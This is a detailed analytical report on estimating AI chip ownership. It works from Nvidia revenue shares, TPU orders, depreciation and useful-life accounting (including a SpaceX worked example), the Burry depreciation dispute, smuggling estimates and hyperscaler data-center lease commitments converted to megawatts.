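Epoch AI started with Bloomberg analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue and the research firm Omdia's estimates of how many Nvidia chips each company bought in 2024. To make the two sets comparable, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts so that the five companies together made up 45% of total revenue. It then took rounded averages of the two sets and divided by 0.88, because data-center products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

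| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled to revenue | Share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's share for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | About 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | About 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | About 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 4.7% | About 5% | 7–8% |

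Because of the scaling, Omdia's figures are useful only for the ratios between companies. Its counts may be too low. Omdia estimated 224,000 chips for Meta, but Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. Epoch AI suggests Omdia may have covered only part of the year.

For 2025, Epoch AI had no comparable analyst estimates, so it adjusted the 2024 shares until they met two constraints. The total had to agree with Nvidia's statement for each quarter, and the figures for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had to stay roughly in line with their capex. The second constraint produced the increases for Meta and Oracle.

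Epoch AI changed Amazon's and Google's shares for other reasons. It first moved one percentage point from Google to Amazon because Bloomberg's latest estimate had Amazon ahead. It then gave each of them two more points, because the four large cloud companies had made up less than 45% in the 2024 estimates and Nvidia was now reporting about 50%. These steps lead to 11% for Amazon and 9% for Google, although Epoch AI's summary gives about 9% for both. For the quarter to January 2026, Epoch AI reduced all five shares to total 53%.

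Press reports helped Epoch AI set a minimum for Amazon's and Google's shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Since $10 billion is about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the year, Epoch AI thinks a share of 5% or less is unlikely for Amazon or Google. The reports are not conclusive, because buyers canceled or delayed some of these orders.

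### Adjusting for hyperscaler discounts

Because of the hyperscalers' discount, a company's share of revenue is not quite its share of chips. Suppose that hyperscalers buy a share *h* of all chips at a discount *d*, and everyone else pays the full price *p*. The average price is then

*hp*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)*p* = *p*(1 − *hd*)

Hyperscalers pay *p*(1 − *d*). Dividing the average price by theirs gives the factor from the Meta example, the number of chips they get for each one bought at the average price:

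(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06. Epoch AI multiplies hyperscalers' chip counts by this factor.

*h* is a share of chips, but Nvidia reports shares of revenue. If hyperscalers provide half the revenue and get a 10% discount, they receive 52.6% of the chips, and the factor is 1.053 instead of 1.056, which hardly matters. Because the total number of chips is fixed, the other buyers in this example get about 5% fewer chips than their share of revenue suggests.

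### Broadcom and Google's TPUs

Vendor records are more useful than capex for estimating Google's TPU holdings. Google owned all TPUs until the end of 2025, so an estimate of total TPU production, based partly on Broadcom's disclosures, was also an estimate of Google's purchases. TPUs are the reason Epoch AI found Google to be the largest holder of AI compute at that date.

Anthropic has ordered TPUs directly from Broadcom, so analysts now have to divide TPUs between buyers too. Broadcom's executives mentioned the orders in December 2025 but did not mention deliveries, so Epoch AI assumes that few or no chips arrived that year. In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of "a very good start" on one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, one gigawatt is roughly 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20% of the TPUs that Epoch AI expects for the year.

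The dollar figures are harder to use. If Anthropic's $21 billion of orders covered only 600,000 chips, each would cost $35,000, more than five times what Google paid per chip in 2025. The orders probably cover complete racks, more than one gigawatt of chips, or both. At Google's price, $21 billion would buy about 3.4 million chips, most of the roughly 4 million TPUs that some analysts forecast for 2026.

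### Checking the allocation

Epoch AI wrote its method in April 2026, a month before Nvidia published the Hyperscale figures, so those figures are a fair test of it. Epoch AI's shares for the five companies add up to about 57% of data-center revenue for fiscal 2026, compared with 54.5% in Nvidia's May figures. The difference is about $5.6 billion, or 112,000 GPUs at $50,000 each, across the five companies. The 2024 estimates were further off, at about 53% compared with Nvidia's 47%. Both totals were too high, and the true gaps may be larger if Hyperscale includes companies outside Epoch AI's five.

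This check tests the group total but not each buyer's share of it. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) gave a rare figure for a single buyer when it announced that AWS would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter. At $50,000 each, these would cost $12.5 billion a quarter, about 12% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Amazon's estimated share of 9 to 11% looks reasonable against that figure, which would fall if Nvidia's revenue keeps growing but rise if newer chips cost more.

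The company that Nvidia moved into Hyperscale in August added $18.1 billion to Hyperscale revenue for fiscal 2026. It was probably not one of Epoch AI's five, because including it raises the share for the quarter to January 2026 to 68%, far above the "slightly over 50%" that Nvidia had given for its top five.

Benzinga (2026) reported that the analyst Gene Munster linked the change to SpaceX, which had recently begun renting out its Colossus data centers. Munster estimated that SpaceX made up about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, but the company that moved accounted for over 6%, so either his estimate is wrong or the company isn't SpaceX.

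The amounts roughly fit SpaceX. The company spent $6.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and $9.7 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. If it bought Hoppers at $40,000 each with the first sum and GB200s at $50,000 each with the second, it received about 650,000 H100e by October 2025. Epoch AI estimated SpaceX's fleet at about 550,000 H100e at the end of that year, based on working data-center capacity, which usually lags behind deliveries. SpaceX spent another $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026, enough for roughly 425,000 H100e that a count of working capacity would mostly have missed.

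These checks all compare dollars, so they cannot detect an error in the price per chip. In its first allocation, from 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 80 to 85% of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from accelerators and that an H100 cost between $20,000 and $40,000. Those assumptions turn the $115 billion of data-center revenue in fiscal 2025 into about 2.4 to 4.8 million GPUs. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 2.8 million for 2024. An analyst who assumed $25,000 per chip would have estimated 3.8 million, and would have overstated every company's purchases by a third even if each company's share of revenue were correct.

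Analysts must re-estimate prices for each new chip generation. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported the first large sales of Nvidia's newest platform, which made up nearly a fifth of data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

### Chips without a listed owner

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60% of all Nvidia compute and SpaceX at least 3%. CoreWeave is probably the largest owner after the hyperscalers. About a quarter of the total belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. The dozens of neoclouds may hold most of that share.

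Some of the unlisted compute belongs to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote to build their countries' own AI capacity. These projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion. Companies own many of them, so this category overlaps heavily with neoclouds. Owners sometimes disclose their holdings. For example, Tesla reported training compute equivalent to 120,000 H100s in September 2025.

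Nvidia also holds chips it has not yet sold or delivered, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership totals. Nvidia's inventory grew from $11 billion to $15 billion in the quarter to July 2025, according to S&P Global, and reached $21 billion by the end of the year. That is about 30% of a quarter's sales, but it understates what the inventory would sell for, because companies normally record inventory at cost. Nvidia's costs are about 25% of its prices, so the inventory would sell for roughly $84 billion if it were all finished products. The real figure is lower because inventory includes parts and unfinished goods.

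Smuggling makes the unlisted quarter of compute harder to divide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Its median estimate for chips that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so smuggled chips may provide more compute than legal ones. Epoch AI assumes that no smuggled chips came from sales attributed to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceX. If so, they make up between a fifteenth and a third of the unlisted compute.

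The known cases mostly involve server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. In 2026, US prosecutors accused several Supermicro employees of diverting at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, of Nvidia servers to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia.

The SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting. Digital Journal's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) linked growing questions about Nvidia's disclosures to scrutiny of its dealings with Megaspeed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reported that the inquiry is at an early stage, that its focus is unclear and that it may end without charges. If Nvidia had to restate its revenue, every estimate that starts from its sales would change. Diversion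 of chips after sale would not by itself change the total, because Nvidia did sell them, but the estimates would assign some chips to the wrong owner.

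## Depreciation and the size and age of a chip fleet

Capex and vendor revenue record a chip when a buyer pays for it or takes delivery. Depreciation starts later, when the chip is ready for use, so it offers a separate estimate of how much equipment a company has running and can give a rough idea of that equipment's age.

### From a yearly charge to a fleet

Large cloud companies generally use straight-line depreciation, with an equal charge every year:

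yearly charge = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

If the company expects no resale value, an analyst can turn the formula around:

equipment in service ≈ yearly charge × useful life

For the hypothetical company that bought 10,000 chips, depreciation of $80 million a year over five years implies $400 million of equipment, or 10,000 chips at $40,000 each.

Estimating the size of a fleet from its annual depreciation charge requires knowing the equipment's useful life. A charge of $2 billion a year could come from $6 billion of equipment with a three-year life, $10 billion with a five-year life or $12 billion with a six-year life. At $50,000 per GPU, those amounts would buy 120,000, 200,000 and 240,000 GPUs. Companies disclose the useful lives they use, but often as a range. A range of five to six years leaves the GPU count uncertain by 20%.

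Timing matters too, because a chip that starts work in October adds only three months of depreciation to that year's charge. With several batches of chips, the charge is a sum:

charge for the year = sum over batches of (cost × fraction of the year in service ÷ useful life)

If a fleet doubles at a steady pace during a year, multiplying the year's depreciation charge by the useful life gives only 75% of the cost of the equipment in service at year-end. Using four times the last quarter's charge instead gives 94%, so quarterly figures are much better for a growing company.

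Companies do not depreciate equipment until they place it in service. Until then, they usually record it as construction in progress, which came to more than $100 billion for the hyperscalers in late 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). An estimate based on depreciation should therefore be lower than one based on purchases. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was operational (3.4 million of 5.0 million H100e), and about 74% of Meta's. A depreciation-based estimate of 3.4 million H100e for Google would therefore be consistent with the purchase records.

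An analyst can estimate the age of a chip fleet by dividing accumulated depreciation (the total charged so far on equipment still on the books) by the yearly charge. At the end of its third year, the hypothetical company has charged $180 million. Dividing that by the yearly charge of $80 million gives 2.25 years, which is exactly how long its chips have been running.

This ratio overstates the average age of the fleet once some chips are fully depreciated. Suppose the company keeps its old chips and puts a second $400 million batch to work at the start of year 7. At the end of that year, accumulated depreciation is $480 million and the yearly charge is $80 million, so the ratio is six years, while the true average age is about 3.6 years. A ratio longer than the useful life is a sign that the company still has fully depreciated equipment, which no longer adds to the yearly charge.

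### Book life, physical life and economic life

The useful life in the accounts, or book life, is management's estimate. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks or somebody scraps it, but its economic life can end years earlier, when running it is no longer profitable.

Electricity costs alone would rarely make a chip uneconomic to run soon. An H100 with its share of the server and network draws about 1.45 kilowatts, which costs about 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey that found long-term rental prices of $1.30 an hour. Rent could fall by more than 80% and still cover electricity, including cooling.

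A company short of power has a stronger reason to replace the chip. A GB200 provides about 1.2 H100e per kilowatt, compared with 0.7 for an H100, so the same power supply supports about 75% more compute with the newer chip. Replacing H100s can therefore make sense even while they still earn money. A chip's economic life depends on how scarce power is and how good the next generation is, so two owners of the same chip can reasonably expect different lives.

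Resale prices give some evidence on economic life. National Law Review cites reporting that H100 systems sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. After three years, straight-line depreciation leaves 50% of the cost on a six-year life and 40% on a five-year life, so the resale prices are weak evidence against a six-year life and hardly any against a five-year life.

The annual depreciation charge excludes chips that are fully depreciated but still running. The share of a fleet it excludes depends on how fast spending grows. Suppose chips run for eight years but are depreciated over five. If a company spends the same amount every year, the charge excludes three-eighths of its running equipment, measured by cost. If spending doubles every year, the charge excludes less than 3%, because nearly all the equipment is less than five years old. AI spending has grown quickly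 enough to keep the excluded share small so far, but that share would increase if spending leveled off.

### SpaceX's depreciation in 2025

SpaceX is a good test of the method because it reports how much its GPU depreciation rose, and outsiders have counts of the chips at its Colossus data centers. Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s from October 2025. Together, these chips make up Epoch AI's minimum of 554,000 H100e.

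The aim is to predict the $1.673 billion rise in GPU depreciation for 2025. SpaceX depreciates servers and networking equipment on a straight-line basis over five to six years, according to its amended S-1 (*S-1/A*, 3 June 2026).

A prediction also needs start dates. SpaceX's *S-1/A* of 1 June defines "nameplate compute draw" as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power each draws, excluding cooling. This was 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024. At 1.45 kilowatts each, 200,000 Hoppers draw 290 megawatts, so nearly all of them were probably in place by then. The table uses assumed start dates of the beginning of September 2024 for half the Hoppers, the beginning of December 2024 for the other half, and July 2025 for the 30,000 Blackwells. It also uses the previous section's prices of $40,000 per Hopper and $50,000 per Blackwell.

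| Batch | Cost | Share of 2024 in service | Share of 2025 in service | Rise in charge, five-year life | Rise in charge, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Hoppers | $4.0 billion | 4/12 | All | $0.53 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 100,000 Hoppers | $4.0 billion | 1/12 | All | $0.73 billion | $0.61 billion |
| 30,000 Blackwells | $1.5 billion | – | 6/12 | $0.15 billion | $0.13 billion |
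| 110,000 GB200s | $5.5 billion | – | 3/12 | $0.28 billion | $0.23 billion |
| Total | $15.0 billion | | | $1.69 billion | $1.41 billion |

The five-year prediction is 1% above the reported rise, and the six-year prediction is 16% below it. The result for 2024 is similar. The same assumptions predict GPU depreciation of $333 million that year with a five-year life and $278 million with a six-year life. SpaceX reported that depreciation of its AI research equipment rose by $321 million in 2024. xAI had little equipment in 2023, so that increase should include nearly all of the 2024 charge.

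Moving the second batch of Hoppers to January or March 2025 changes the five-year prediction only to $1.76 billion or $1.63 billion, respectively. But if the Hoppers cost $30,000 each, the five-year prediction falls to $1.38 billion, which is 18% too low, and the six-year prediction falls to $1.15 billion. A $10,000 error in the price of a Hopper therefore changes the prediction about as much as a one-year difference in useful life.

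Leased chips complicate the comparison. In November 2025, SpaceX sold some AI infrastructure and leased it back, but the deal counted as a loan under accounting rules. SpaceX recorded about $4.5 billion of debt and kept the equipment on its books, so depreciation on any GPUs in the deal should still be in its figures. Other leased assets are on a separate balance sheet line, with $330 million of amortization (the equivalent of depreciation) in 2025 and none in 2024. It is unclear whether these are GPUs, or whether the $1.673 billion includes them.

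Some of the Hoppers may well be leased. At the end of 2024, SpaceX had $6.9 billion of servers and networking equipment, including what it used to run the social network X. That is less than the $8 billion that 200,000 Hoppers would cost at $40,000 each, but adding the $1.7 billion of leased assets brings the total to $8.6 billion. If the leased assets were 42,000 of the Hoppers and the reported rise includes their amortization, the predictions become $1.71 billion with a five-year life, which still fits better, and $1.48 billion with a six-year life.

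### Chips missing from the count

The chip count may be incomplete despite the close match for 2025. SpaceX put its nameplate compute draw at 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but the counted chips need only about 0.58 gigawatts. The difference could power roughly 100,000 more GB200s, or between 80,000 and 128,000 given the rounding.

The balance sheet supports the same conclusion. Servers and networking equipment rose from $6.9 billion to $22.7 billion during 2025. That increase of $15.8 billion is more than twice the $7.0 billion that the Blackwells in the count would have cost. It is also fairly close to the $18.1 billion that Nvidia's reclassified customer spent in the year to January 2026, which strengthens the case that the customer was SpaceX.

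If SpaceX had extra chips, the annual charge alone isn't enough to work out how long it expects its chips to last, because the charge also depends on how many there were and when they started work. If another 126,000 GB200s started in October, a six-year useful life would give exactly the reported $1.673 billion. If about 100,000 started in December, a five-year life would give $1.78 billion, only 6% too high.

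The next quarter is a better guide to the size of the fleet. SpaceX reported that GPU depreciation in January to March 2026 was $908 million higher than a year earlier. The original count differs between the two quarters only by the 140,000 Blackwells, which would add $350 million with a five-year life or $292 million with a six-year life. The count therefore accounts for well under half of the increase.

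Depreciation of $908 million a quarter, or $3.6 billion a year, implies $18.2 billion of additional GPUs if they are depreciated over five years and $21.8 billion if over six. SpaceX's nameplate draw rose from 0.8 to 1.0 gigawatts during the quarter. If it averaged 0.9, it was 0.6 gigawatts higher than a year earlier, enough for about 287,000 GB200s costing $14.4 billion. Both this estimate and the $15.8 billion increase on the balance sheet, which excludes anything bought in 2026, are closer to the five-year figure.

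SpaceX's GPUs therefore more likely have a useful life of five years, though six years could fit if newer chips cost more than $50,000 each. An analyst who took the 1% match for 2025 as proof of 340,000 chips would have missed about 100,000 by the end of that year, and probably more by March.

### How companies have changed useful lives

Between 2020 and 2024, many large technology companies lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers. In 2025, two of the largest changed it, one lengthening it and the other shortening it, as the table shows. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, compiled the table's dollar amounts from company disclosures.

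| Company | Changes in server life, in years | Effect of a 2025 change on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), 6 to 5 for some servers (2025) | $1.4 billion more |
| Meta | 4 to 5 in steps (2022–2023), 5 to 5.5 for most servers (2025) | $2.92 billion less |
| Microsoft | 3 to 4 (2020), 4 to 6 (2022) | – |
| Alphabet | 3 to 4 (2021), 4 to 6 (2023) | – |
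| Oracle | 5 to 6 (by 2025) | – |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 (2023) | – |

Some smaller companies were still lengthening the useful lives they use for depreciation in 2026. Fastly, which runs a network for delivering web content, raised its estimate from five years to six. Microsoft's July 2026 change applied only to buildings.

When a company changes an asset's useful life, it spreads the remaining book value over the remaining life and leaves past years' depreciation unchanged. For a while afterwards, multiplying annual depreciation by the new useful life gives the wrong original cost. For example, two-year-old servers that cost $10 billion and have a five-year life have a book value of $6 billion and depreciate by $2 billion a year. If the company extends the life to 5.5 years, it spreads the $6 billion over 3.5 years, or $1.71 billion a year. Multiplying that by 5.5 gives $9.4 billion, 6% less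 than the servers cost.

The effect of a change can itself be informative, since it depends on how much equipment the company has and how old it is:

change in yearly charge = cost × (old life − new life) ÷ (old life × (new life − age))

The $2.92 billion reduction in Meta's annual depreciation is consistent with about $102 billion of equipment if the equipment is two years old, or $73 billion if it is three years old. Both estimates include ordinary servers and networks as well as AI chips, so they are at best upper limits on what Meta paid for the chips.

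Amazon's disclosures are more useful because they show the effect growing. Hudson Labs' figures imply that the shorter life added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025, $280 million in the second, $392 million in the third and about $510 million in the fourth. Depreciating a new server over five years instead of six adds 1/30 of its cost to the yearly charge, or 1/120 to the quarterly charge. The increase of roughly $294 million therefore suggests that Amazon put about $35 billion of new equipment on the shorter life between the first quarter and the fourth. Rounding in the full-year figure could move this estimate by $6 billion either way.

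That is more than the roughly $20 billion Amazon seems to have paid Nvidia in all of 2025. The shorter-lived group probably also includes Trainium servers, networking equipment or ordinary servers. Even so, it is narrower than AWS's total capex and excludes buildings.

Meta's saving shrank over the same year, from an average of $790 million a quarter in the first half to $630 million in the fourth quarter, even though its fleet was growing. A longer life postpones depreciation without reducing the total, so servers that would have been fully depreciated in 2025 under the old life were still adding to the charge under the new one.

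Early retirements can mislead an analyst much more. When a company retires equipment before the end of its book life, it has to write off the remaining value quickly. Amazon recorded about $920 million of these charges in late 2024 from retiring some servers and networking equipment early. An analyst who treated this as ordinary depreciation on a six-year life would have added $5.5 billion of equipment, the equivalent of 110,000 GB200s, to their estimate of Amazon's fleet when Amazon was removing equipment. If they had first multiplied the quarterly charge by four to annualize it, they would have added $22 billion.

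### Michael Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that the big cloud companies were overstating their profits by depreciating AI hardware too slowly. Burry thinks the hardware's economic life is two to three years, while the companies depreciate it over four to six. He estimates that the shorter lives would reduce their reported earnings by more than $176 billion in total over 2026 to 2028.

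Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have found that the chips last and stay in use that long. This answers a claim that the chips wear out or sit idle after three years, but is a weaker answer to a claim that their economic life is short, since a chip can stay busy while the price of its output falls.

Another reply to Burry, from National Law Review, is that in accounting terms extending a useful life is a change of estimate, not fraud or the correction of an error, provided the company has evidence for it. Companies with different workloads and cooling can properly choose different lives for the same hardware. But the rules do not require straight-line depreciation, and the same article suggests that larger charges in the early years might better match how quickly H100s lose resale value. This partly concedes Burry's point, because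 it would reduce profits now without shortening the useful life.

Spending has since grown so much that the disputed amount should be larger. Suppose half of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 goes to servers and chips, and that they depreciate them over six years. Cutting that to three years would add $61 billion a year to depreciation. If the equipment bought in 2026 starts work in the middle of that year, the extra depreciation would total about $152 billion by the end of 2028.

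This is a large sum for investors, but the dispute matters much less for counting chips. To estimate what equipment originally cost, an analyst multiplies the annual depreciation charge by the life the company uses in its accounts, even if that life is too optimistic. For example, $60 billion of equipment produces a charge of $10 billion a year over six years or $20 billion a year over three, and multiplying each charge by its own life gives $60 billion both times. If the company switched to three years for new equipment and the analyst kept multiplying by six, the estimate for that equipment would be twice its actual cost.

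Burry's view would affect the count if owners acted on it and scrapped chips after three years. If spending doubles every year, scrapping chips at three years instead of six removes only about 11% of the fleet by cost, and a smaller share measured in H100e because the older chips are slower. If spending is constant, it removes half of the fleet by cost. When one company retires a chip, the world's supply of compute does not always fall, because another company may keep using it, as the resale market for H100s shows.

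## Data-center leases and the capacity behind them

Depreciation covers equipment a company already runs. Lease footnotes can show capacity years earlier, because a company usually signs for a data center long before it installs equipment there. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), an explainer on the finance site Second Order, reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together had about $1.3 trillion of signed leases that had not started as of their latest filings. Dividing a company's total by a typical rent per megawatt gives a rough estimate of capacity. The result depends heavily on what the leases include and how long they run, and companies disclose little about either.

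### What counts as a lease

US companies account for leases under ASC 842, a standard the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in 2016. Under ASC 842, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. Control means the customer gets nearly all the benefit of the asset and decides how to use it. A company that takes over a whole data hall clearly meets this test.

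Tenants must put nearly every lease longer than a year on the balance sheet. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five conditions:

- the tenant will own the asset at the end;
- the tenant is reasonably certain to use an option to buy it;
- the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life (companies often use 75% as the cutoff);
- the payments are worth nearly all of the asset's value (often 90%);
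- the asset is so specialized that the landlord would have no other use for it.

Every other lease is an operating lease. The distinction changes a company's capex but should not change its footnote total of leases not yet commenced, which normally covers both classes. The total is therefore a steadier measure than capex in this respect. According to techstock01, in *Microsoft*, Microsoft's switch to longer building lives cut its 2026 capex forecast from about $190 billion to $175 billion, but the footnote would still include the same leases at the same amount.

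A lease commences on the day the landlord makes the asset available to the tenant. If a company signs a lease in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029, it records no asset or liability for the lease until 2029, apart from any rent it pays in advance. Companies normally account for undelivered services this way. In *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Moody's analyst David Gonzales said that the companies had not "avoided a liability through structuring".

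The amount in the footnote is also larger than the liability later recorded on the balance sheet, because companies add up the future payments without discounting them. For example, fifteen equal yearly payments that total $7.0 billion are worth about $4.5 billion at a 6% discount rate. When that lease starts, the footnote amount falls by $7.0 billion, but liabilities rise by only about $4.5 billion.

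### Buildings, chips and cloud contracts

Rent for buildings seems to make up most of the hyperscalers' lease totals. The tenant usually gets a hall with power and cooling and fills it with its own servers. Hut 8, a bitcoin-mining company that now also builds AI data centers, has a lease of this kind at its River Bend site in Louisiana. The lease is triple-net, meaning the tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent.

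Other leases include the chips. In June 2026, Broadcom arranged for an investor to buy racks of its AI chips and lease them to a customer for five years, and agreed to cover up to $29 billion if the customer fails to pay. Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet* excerpts Broadcom's disclosure. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of June, and its chip leases last about five years, compared with 20 years for its power deals.

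A cloud contract may be a service rather than a lease. If the cloud company can freely move a customer's work between servers, the customer does not control an identified asset, and the contract is a service. A contract that gives the customer sole use of a particular cluster may be a lease. Oracle has reported cloud capacity under both leases and purchase obligations. In November 2025, it described its $248 billion of uncommenced leases as related to "data centers and cloud capacity arrangements", and separately listed $10 billion of purchase and other obligations, mainly for cloud capacity. By May 2026, it was describing its uncommenced leases as data-center arrangements only.

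At the end of September 2026, Meta had committed $355.7 billion to leases that had not yet started and $454.5 billion to other non-cancelable contracts, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026). Many of the other contracts are for outside cloud capacity, energy or consumer hardware. Meta had also agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, an amount that could shrink if the provider sells some of that capacity to other customers.

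Meta's non-cancelable contracts had nearly doubled in six months from the $237.7 billion that *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its first-quarter accounts, reported for March. An analyst who counts only leases will therefore miss a large part of the compute Meta expects to use. But converting all $825 billion into megawatts would overstate data-center capacity, because the total includes orders for headsets. Sean (2026) points out in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that the large buyers count purchase commitments differently, which also makes companies hard to compare.

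### Renewals and short terms

Many data-center leases let the tenant renew. The tenant includes rent for a renewal period in its reported lease commitments only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, takes this to mean more than 70% certain. Few tenants can be that sure about an AI data center, because the equipment inside lasts about four to six years and renewing the lease may also mean paying to replace most of the chips.

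Landlords often want a guarantee in exchange for a short first term. With a residual value guarantee, the tenant promises to make up the shortfall if it leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed sum. The tenant records a liability for the guarantee only once a payment is probable. A tenant that thinks it will probably renew, but is not reasonably certain, can therefore leave both the renewal rent and the guarantee out of its liabilities.

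Including renewal options can make a large difference to the lease sum a tenant reports. Hut 8 values its River Bend lease at about $7.0 billion for the first 15 years and up to $17.7 billion with renewals, so a tenant that reported only the first term would leave out 60% of the possible rent. Meta's lease of its Hyperion campus in Louisiana has a four-year first term worth $12.3 billion, with options to extend to 20 years. At the same yearly rent, 20 years would cost about $62 billion.

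Moody's expects AI to shorten lease terms from the 10 to 15 years that were normal in the United States. The Louisiana lease fits that expectation, but several of the largest commitments do not. Oracle's uncommenced leases run for 15 to 19 years, and Meta signed about $68 billion of 18-to-20-year leases in July 2026, according to the business site BTW Media. A company's total may therefore combine four-year and twenty-year leases on similar buildings, with the longer lease counting for at least five times as much.

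### How large the totals are

Moody's calculated that the five hyperscalers had $969 billion in future lease payments at the end of 2025. Of this, $307 billion was for leases that had already started ($202 billion for operating leases and $105 billion for finance leases). The other $662 billion was for leases that had not yet started, up from $231 billion a year earlier.

The table gives uncommenced leases for each company where a figure is available. Companies end their quarters on different dates, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

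| Company | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $155 billion (December) | $329.1 billion (June) | – |
| Oracle | $248 billion (November) | $260 billion (May) | – |
| Meta | $104 billion (December) | $279.0 billion (June) | $355.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.6 billion (September) | $85.2 billion (June) | About $131 billion |
| All five, including Amazon | $662 billion | – | About $1,304 billion (latest filings) |

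The late-2025 figures for Microsoft and Meta come from a Bloomberg analysis that Particle.news' *Microsoft and Meta Add Nearly $50 Billion Each in Future Data-Center Leases* summarized. Alphabet's September figure is its June total plus the 53.2% quarterly rise that Sean reported. Subtracting Meta's and Alphabet's figures from the five-company total leaves about $818 billion for Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon together.

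Meta's total has grown fastest. It was $35.3 billion in March 2025, according to the data site OpenCapital, and rose tenfold over the next 18 months. Microsoft's rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in the year to June 2026.

These totals include more than rent for data halls. Alphabet's September 2025 total included a purchase option that the company was reasonably certain to exercise, so part of the sum was the price of an asset. Meta's September 2026 total covers energy infrastructure as well as data centers, colocation (space in a shared data center) and networks. Meta did not list energy in its June total, so some of the increase since then may not have added room for chips.

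### From dollars to megawatts

The basic conversion is:

megawatts = total payments ÷ (price per megawatt-year × term in years)

A megawatt-year is one megawatt of capacity rented for a year. Tenants seldom disclose what they pay per megawatt-year, but smaller landlords often disclose the power, length and value of a lease, because a single contract can transform their business. The table uses the IT power and contract values that three of these landlords announced when they signed their leases.

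| Landlord and site | IT power | Term | Contract value | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital, first two buildings in North Dakota | 250 MW | About 15 years | About $7 billion | $1.9 million |
| Hut 8, River Bend | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.9 million |
| TeraWulf, Abernathy, Texas | 168 MW | 25 years | About $9.5 billion | $2.3 million |

TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner that moved into AI, seems to charge more, probably because its lease is longer. Its rent rises every year, so a longer lease has a higher average rent. Hut 8's renewal options are worth $10.7 billion, or 1.53 times the value of the first term. If they add another 15 years, Hut 8's rent must grow by about 2.9% a year, because 1.029^15 is about 1.53. With 3% annual growth, a rent that starts at $1.54 million per megawatt averages $1.9 million over 15 years and $2.2 million over 25, so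 all three landlords may be charging nearly the same starting rent.

A lease that includes chips costs about four times as much as a lease for the building alone. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, a megawatt of IT power supports about 476 GB200s, which cost $23.8 million at $50,000 each. Leasing them for five years on the terms of the earlier example, $95 million a year for $400 million of chips, costs $5.65 million a year. The building adds $1.9 million, for a total of about $7.5 million per megawatt-year. Rental prices for older chips are similar, with H100s at $1.30 an hour bringing in about $7.9 million per megawatt-year, including electricity.

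The next table applies these prices to Meta's $279 billion at the end of June. Meta did not list energy leases in the June figure, which makes it a better basis than the September total. Building rents start at $1.54 million and rise by 3% a year.

| What the leases cover | Average price per megawatt-year | Term | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings alone | $1.8 million | 10 years | 15.5 GW |
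| Buildings alone | $1.9 million | 15 years | 9.8 GW |
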